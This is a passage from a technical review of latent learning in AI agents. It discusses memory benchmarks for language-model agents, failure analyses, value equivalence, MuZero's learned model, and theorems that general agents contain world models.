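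These two rates cover only one model, one kind of memory and facts that had changed. The retrieved text often contained both the old value and the new one without showing which was current. When the same model received the full history in order, it succeeded on 95 to 100% of these tasks. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from confusion over which value to use. The program also missed some values that the agent had used in a different format, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

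Old values can't explain every failure, however. When a task required several facts at once, the agent failed to use all of them in up to half of the episodes in one domain, even with the complete history.

Mishra and Mishra report task success rates for other models. On changed facts, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded between 30% and 95% of the time with retrieved memories, depending on the type of work. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75% of the time in customer service, compared with 100% when it had the full history. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time with the full history, because it quoted the remembered refund and then asked for a supervisor's confirmation. The only evidence for the new amount was the customer's claim. A program that looks only for the value in a command would count this response as ignoring the fact, although asking for confirmation may be the right thing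 to do.

This is not a latent learning test, because a customer who says "not yet" is telling the agent that the refund will matter later. But it shows why such a test should check separately whether the fact reached the agent's input. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) does this and finds that, with stronger memory systems, a larger share of errors comes from facts that the system retrieved but the agent did not use, though failing to retrieve the fact is still the most common error.

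### Details that become useful in a later session

Most tests of memory across sessions use information that already mattered when the agent encountered it. For example, *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents buy products that must fit earlier purchases. *DMV-Bench* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests memory for details that were irrelevant when the agent encountered them.

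The agents compare furniture in a simulated online shop. Each product photograph contains a small added object, such as a red baseball cap, which the shop's text never mentions and the instructions do not ask about. After each session, the researchers clear the agent's context and keep only its external memory. Later, a user asks for the product with the red baseball cap, and the agent has to find it.

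Without a memory of the images, agents scored 0%. The table gives success in percent for agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| What the memory stores | After 5 sessions | After 15 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Written captions of the photographs | 58.9 | 50.5 |
| Photographs and captions | 82.7 | 71.3 |

The captions described the added object correctly, including its colour, in only 16.5% of cases. Agents with only captions may have done better than this because a partial description was enough or they could look at the photographs again while searching the shop. The advantage of keeping the photographs is to be expected if a caption-writer has to guess which details will matter.

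The exposure phase suits a test of latent learning, but the later request makes the test easier by naming the detail. The agent doesn't have to recognize for itself that something it saw earlier is now useful. The memory also saved every product page automatically, so the agent never had to decide what to keep.

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses requests that do not name the earlier detail they depend on. For example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, 38 sessions later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons normally contain almond flour, so a good answer has to take the allergy into account. This is a borderline latent learning test because the allergy was the subject of the earlier message, although the user had not yet asked for anything that depended on it.

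There were 125 such tasks. The best of six memory systems recalled every fact when asked directly. When the request only implied the fact, the six systems led to a suitable answer at most 14.4% of the time, compared with 16.0% for a plain search of past messages. The model, GPT-5-mini, answered 84.0% correctly when the fact was in its prompt. The main problem was retrieval: the memory systems delivered the relevant fact for at most 12.0% of the requests. A search for text resembling "macarons" is unlikely to return a message about an allergy.

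The memory helped with even fewer than 16.0% of the requests. The plain search found the fact for only 6.4% of them, so at least 12 of its 20 successful answers were produced without retrieving the fact. For example, a recipe might warn about almonds no matter who asks. Li and colleagues could measure how often this happens by making the same requests after a history in which the user never mentions the fact.

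They also tried a file of up to 200 lines about the user, which a model rewrote after every session and which was always in the prompt. With this file, 68.8% of the answers were suitable. The model that writes the file has to guess what will matter, as Ye and colleagues' explorers did, but its job is easier because a user's allergy is more obviously worth writing down than a baseball cap in a photograph of a chair.

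## What the failures show about goal-independent world models

When food appears in a maze, a rat may still go the wrong way for at least four reasons. It may never have entered the arm with the food. It may have passed the food and retained nothing. It may remember the food only when it is in that arm. Or it may know the way from the start of the maze but turn towards the water out of habit. The rat gets the same score in all four cases. Machines can fail in the same four ways, and the experiments include a likely case of each.

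| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The learner never met the information | A record of its exploration does not contain the information | On AutumnBench, Claude 4 Sonnet apparently never waited to see whether a blue square would move by itself |
| It met the information but did not store it | The record contains the information, but the learner can't produce it even from the original cue | A language-model agent examined two side tables and wrote only "various objects" in its notes |
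| It stored the information but can reach it only through the original cue | It answers the original cue, fails the new task, and succeeds once the information is in its input | Small models could recite a codebook's definition but could not encode with its unused entries |
| It can reach the information but does not act on it | It fails with the information in its input, or after stating it | An office agent had the latest value in its prompt in 55 episodes and left it out of its commands in 25 |

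The checks have to come in this order because a learner can't store what it never encountered or act on what it didn't store. They also have to cover the same items as the test, since a learner may fail at different points on different items. If it gets past each of the four points 80% of the time, it will pass only about 41% of the tests, even though no single part of it works badly.

The side tables are easy to check because anyone can read what the agent recorded, but weights are harder. The codebook models passed component checks on the entries they could not use, so they must have stored those entries. Nobody has run a recall check on the gridworld agents, which did poorly at finding held-out objects even though their training made them reconstruct or predict what they saw. These agents may not have stored where the objects were, or they may have stored the locations but been able to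 recall an object only on reaching the right door.

The difference between not storing a fact and storing it so that only one cue retrieves it is partly a matter of definition. A network that completes "Plato taught" with "Aristotle" has stored something, but perhaps nothing that helps it answer who taught Aristotle. One could test this by training it briefly on reversed questions and comparing how fast it learns the answers for familiar and new facts. Faster learning on the familiar facts would mean that the forward training had stored something useful for the reversed questions.

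### Why training for a goal might tie knowledge to it

Training does not reward a network for storing a fact in a form that other tasks could use. Lampinen and colleagues expected their models to fail for this reason, and they suggest that learning in the weights may stay closer to the original task or format than episodic memory does.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of how little a planning agent can get away with knowing. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on a model that gives the right answers in the calculations the agent will actually do. The basic calculation is the Bellman update, which revises the value of a state by looking one step ahead:

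T_π v(s) = average of [r + γv(s′)]

Here v is the current estimate of each state's value. The average is over the actions that policy π might choose in s and the next states s′ that the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every policy and value function in those sets.

For example, suppose an environment has two states, a red room and a blue room, and two actions, staying and crossing to the other room. The agent has a false model in which crossing does nothing. Its current goal gives a reward of 1 per step in either room, so with γ at 0.9, each room is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The table shows what the update computes for crossing from the red room.

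| | Real environment | False model |
|---|---|---|
| Next room | Blue | Red |
| Both rooms are worth 10 and the step pays 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Blue is worth 10, red is worth 0 and the step pays nothing | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

While the agent pursues the first goal, being wrong about every crossing doesn't hurt its performance. If it later has to reach the blue room, its model implies that it can't get there from the red room, even if it has made that crossing thousands of times.

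Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. If all policies and value functions are included, only the true model remains, provided the agent can represent it. In the two rooms, a single value function that differs between red and blue rules out every false account of the crossings, as long as the policies cover both actions. An environment with 100 states can require up to 100 value functions, none a weighted sum of the others.

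These results show that an agent can do well at its current goal with a model that is useless for another goal, but not that training will produce such a model. The true model is also value equivalent, so a network might learn it instead.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is a good system to test for knowledge tied to its goal. It encodes its current situation as a list of numbers, predicts how each action would change the list, and searches through these predictions to choose a move. Training compares its predicted rewards, values and action probabilities with targets from real play and from the search. The predicted next state has no target of its own, so, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, such a model can predict value correctly but be wrong about what the agent would observe. *Proper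 Value Equivalence* (2021) connects this kind of training with the theory of value equivalence.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far training achieves value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. They then compared the reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions earned.

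The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were very accurate a few steps ahead, but the errors grew with distance, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training covered. The researchers also tested the model on every sequence of eight actions with the pole, and of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model's prediction. Models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies the same agents later learned, at least with the pole and the spacecraft. An agent with such a model can't easily discover a better policy by planning, because it doesn't recognize one as better.

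MuZero normally searches with the help of a policy network, which favours actions the agent already tends to take. He and colleagues instead weighted all actions equally and estimated the value of distant positions by random play inside the model. Search with the learned model then worked to some extent with the pole, but failed completely with the spacecraft and in Breakout. The same search did much better with a perfect model. The policy network therefore seems both to speed up the search and to keep it among actions whose results the learned model can predict.

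These failures look like goal-bound knowledge, but a lack of experience could also explain them. An agent rarely sees what follows from actions it rarely takes, so any model trained on its play might make the same errors. He and colleagues suggest comparing training methods, but they did not train a second model on the same data to predict the next observation. If that model evaluated the unlikely sequences well, the value-based training would be the cause of the errors, but if it did equally badly, the data probably lacked the needed information.

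The study also kept the reward the same throughout, so it shows that MuZero's model transfers poorly to other ways of pursuing the same goal. A latent learning test would change the goal itself, which should be harder for MuZero because its model predicts only the old reward and would need further training before it could evaluate a new one.

### A proof that capable agents have world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that goal-directed training can't avoid producing a world model if it produces a sufficiently general agent. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

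- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules do not change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state.
- The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness.
- A goal may require several things in sequence, and may offer alternative sequences. The largest number of steps in any sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

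The last assumption is a bound on regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem states that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent at goals of depth up to 101. The estimate is then within √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1 of the true value. For any δ below 1, a large enough n makes the error as small as desired.

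The proof infers the probabilities from which of two outcomes the agent bets on. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways, and its first action commits it to one. If it goes left first, it must get through the door at most k times in 10 pushes, and if it goes right first, it must get through more than k times. The chance of getting through at most twice is 38%, and at most three times is 65%, so the best possible agent goes right when k is 2 or less and left when k is 3 or more. From this switch, the researcher can infer that the door opens on between about 26% and 35% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide. A less reliable agent may switch at the wrong k, which widens the range. The researcher repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

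The theorem is uninformative about an agent that is competent only at immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that we can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from an agent's choices on goals it must achieve with its very next step, even if those choices are perfect. To choose between two doors, such an agent only has to know which opens more often. Even a far-sighted agent need not know about very rare transitions, and the estimate of a rare transition's probability can be badly wrong relative to its true value.

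Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. An environment with 20 fully visible states is a very easy case, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on a large language model.

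### Extensions from 2026

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has a 50% chance of success, which is at least half the best possible chance, yet its choices carry no information about the door. The paper also covers environments the agent sees only in part, and agents competent at fewer goals.

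*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of goals. Suppose one bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that picks the worse bet 3% of the time wins 73.5% of the time, which is 2% below the best possible rate. Low average regret therefore means the agent rarely picks the worse bet when the odds differ widely, so its choices over many values of k reveal the probabilities.

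Nayebi also proves a result about memory that applies to MERLIN's T-maze. When the agent returns to the junction and the doors are closed, it sees the same thing whether the object it needs is on the left or the right. If its memory were also the same in both cases, it would choose the wrong door in at least one of them, so an agent that reliably chooses the correct door must have a memory that differs between the two.

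*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues, 2026) argues for a partial version of the claim. If a robot can carry out basic instructions, such as picking up any block with nothing on top of it, whatever its larger task, it must be able to predict the results of those actions, but it need not model everything else on the table.

### Why both arguments can be right

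The theorem shows that an agent already competent at a wide range of goals has a world model. A latent learning test measures whether an agent competent at the goals it practised is also competent at one it did not practise. An agent that fails the test does not meet the theorem's assumption of competence for that goal, so its failure can't contradict the theorem.

Value equivalence leads to the same conclusion. In the two rooms, an agent can be perfect at the first goal without knowing what crossing does, but it can't reliably get from red to blue on request unless its choices reflect that crossing works. Each new goal of this kind rules out some false models, and a rich enough set of goals leaves only the true one. Nayebi is explicit that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that are "never tested by the goals".

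This helps explain which knowledge should carry over to a new goal. A gridworld agent that can reach 15 objects efficiently from anywhere in a maze must know a good deal about the doors and rooms, which would also help it reach the other five objects. But it can succeed with the 15 without knowing where the other five are, so it could have an accurate model of the layout and still have to search for the red sphere.

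The remaining disagreement is about what training does in practice. Richens and colleagues suggest that practice at many tasks forces an agent to learn a world model, which could then support tasks it never practised. Lampinen and colleagues' reversal results show that this doesn't happen automatically, but the networks they trained could succeed in training by memorizing each fact separately. The theorem's goals are harder to memorize because they combine steps in so many ways. An experiment could vary the number and depth of the practised goals while holding out the same set of test goals, and record when, if ever, agents begin to succeed at the test goals.

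### Inferring that a model is missing

A failed test does not show that the learner has no world model. Warrier and colleagues provided one agent with a perfect model by giving it direct access to each AutumnBench program, and it still did worse than people, partly because it planned only ten moves ahead. Richens and colleagues likewise acknowledge that if an agent learns a good model but plans badly with it, their method could miss knowledge that is visible in the network's internal activity.

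If a learner passes the component checks and still fails, it is often reasonable to conclude only that the knowledge tested was not goal-independent, at least under the conditions of the test. The learner may have other knowledge that is goal-independent. The codebook models, for example, had learned an encoding procedure that they could apply to definitions they had never seen.

A small change in test conditions can make knowledge usable. Balesni and colleagues' models did far better on two-step questions when they could write out the steps, so a researcher who tested them only without written steps would have underestimated what they could do with the facts in their weights.

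### Inferring that a map is usable

Finding a map in a learner's internal activity also doesn't show that the learner can use it. Researchers often look for these maps with a probe, a small program they train to read a particular fact, such as the agent's position, from the activity. Richens and colleagues point out that when a probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the combination of the two. Similarly, a video of someone walking through a maze contains enough information to draw a map, but it has no mechanism for planning a route. The language models that Lepori and colleagues studied had grid-like activity but mostly could not answer questions about the grid.

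Their models were much better at the one-step task of continuing a walk by naming a neighbouring word. Richens and colleagues' result on immediate goals suggests why one-step success is poor evidence of a model that would support longer plans, although the result concerns agents choosing actions and so does not apply directly.

The probabilities recovered by the betting method have a similar limitation. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a model is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The experimenter offers the agent many different bets and calculates the probabilities from where its choices change. The agent may be unable to do the same with its own choices. The paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is better than "need", which could suggest that the agent consults the model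 when it acts.

Better evidence comes from changing the representation and observing what the learner does, as Qin and colleagues did when they swapped one family member for another. Richens and colleagues warn that this approach can become circular if researchers assume that the agent will adapt sensibly to every such change, because that amounts to assuming a causal world model. This is less of a problem when researchers make a specific change and measure its effect rather than assume it.

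They also have to make the change during the right task. Park and colleagues altered the map while a model was continuing a walk, so their result doesn't show whether the map has any effect when the model has to find the word two squares down.
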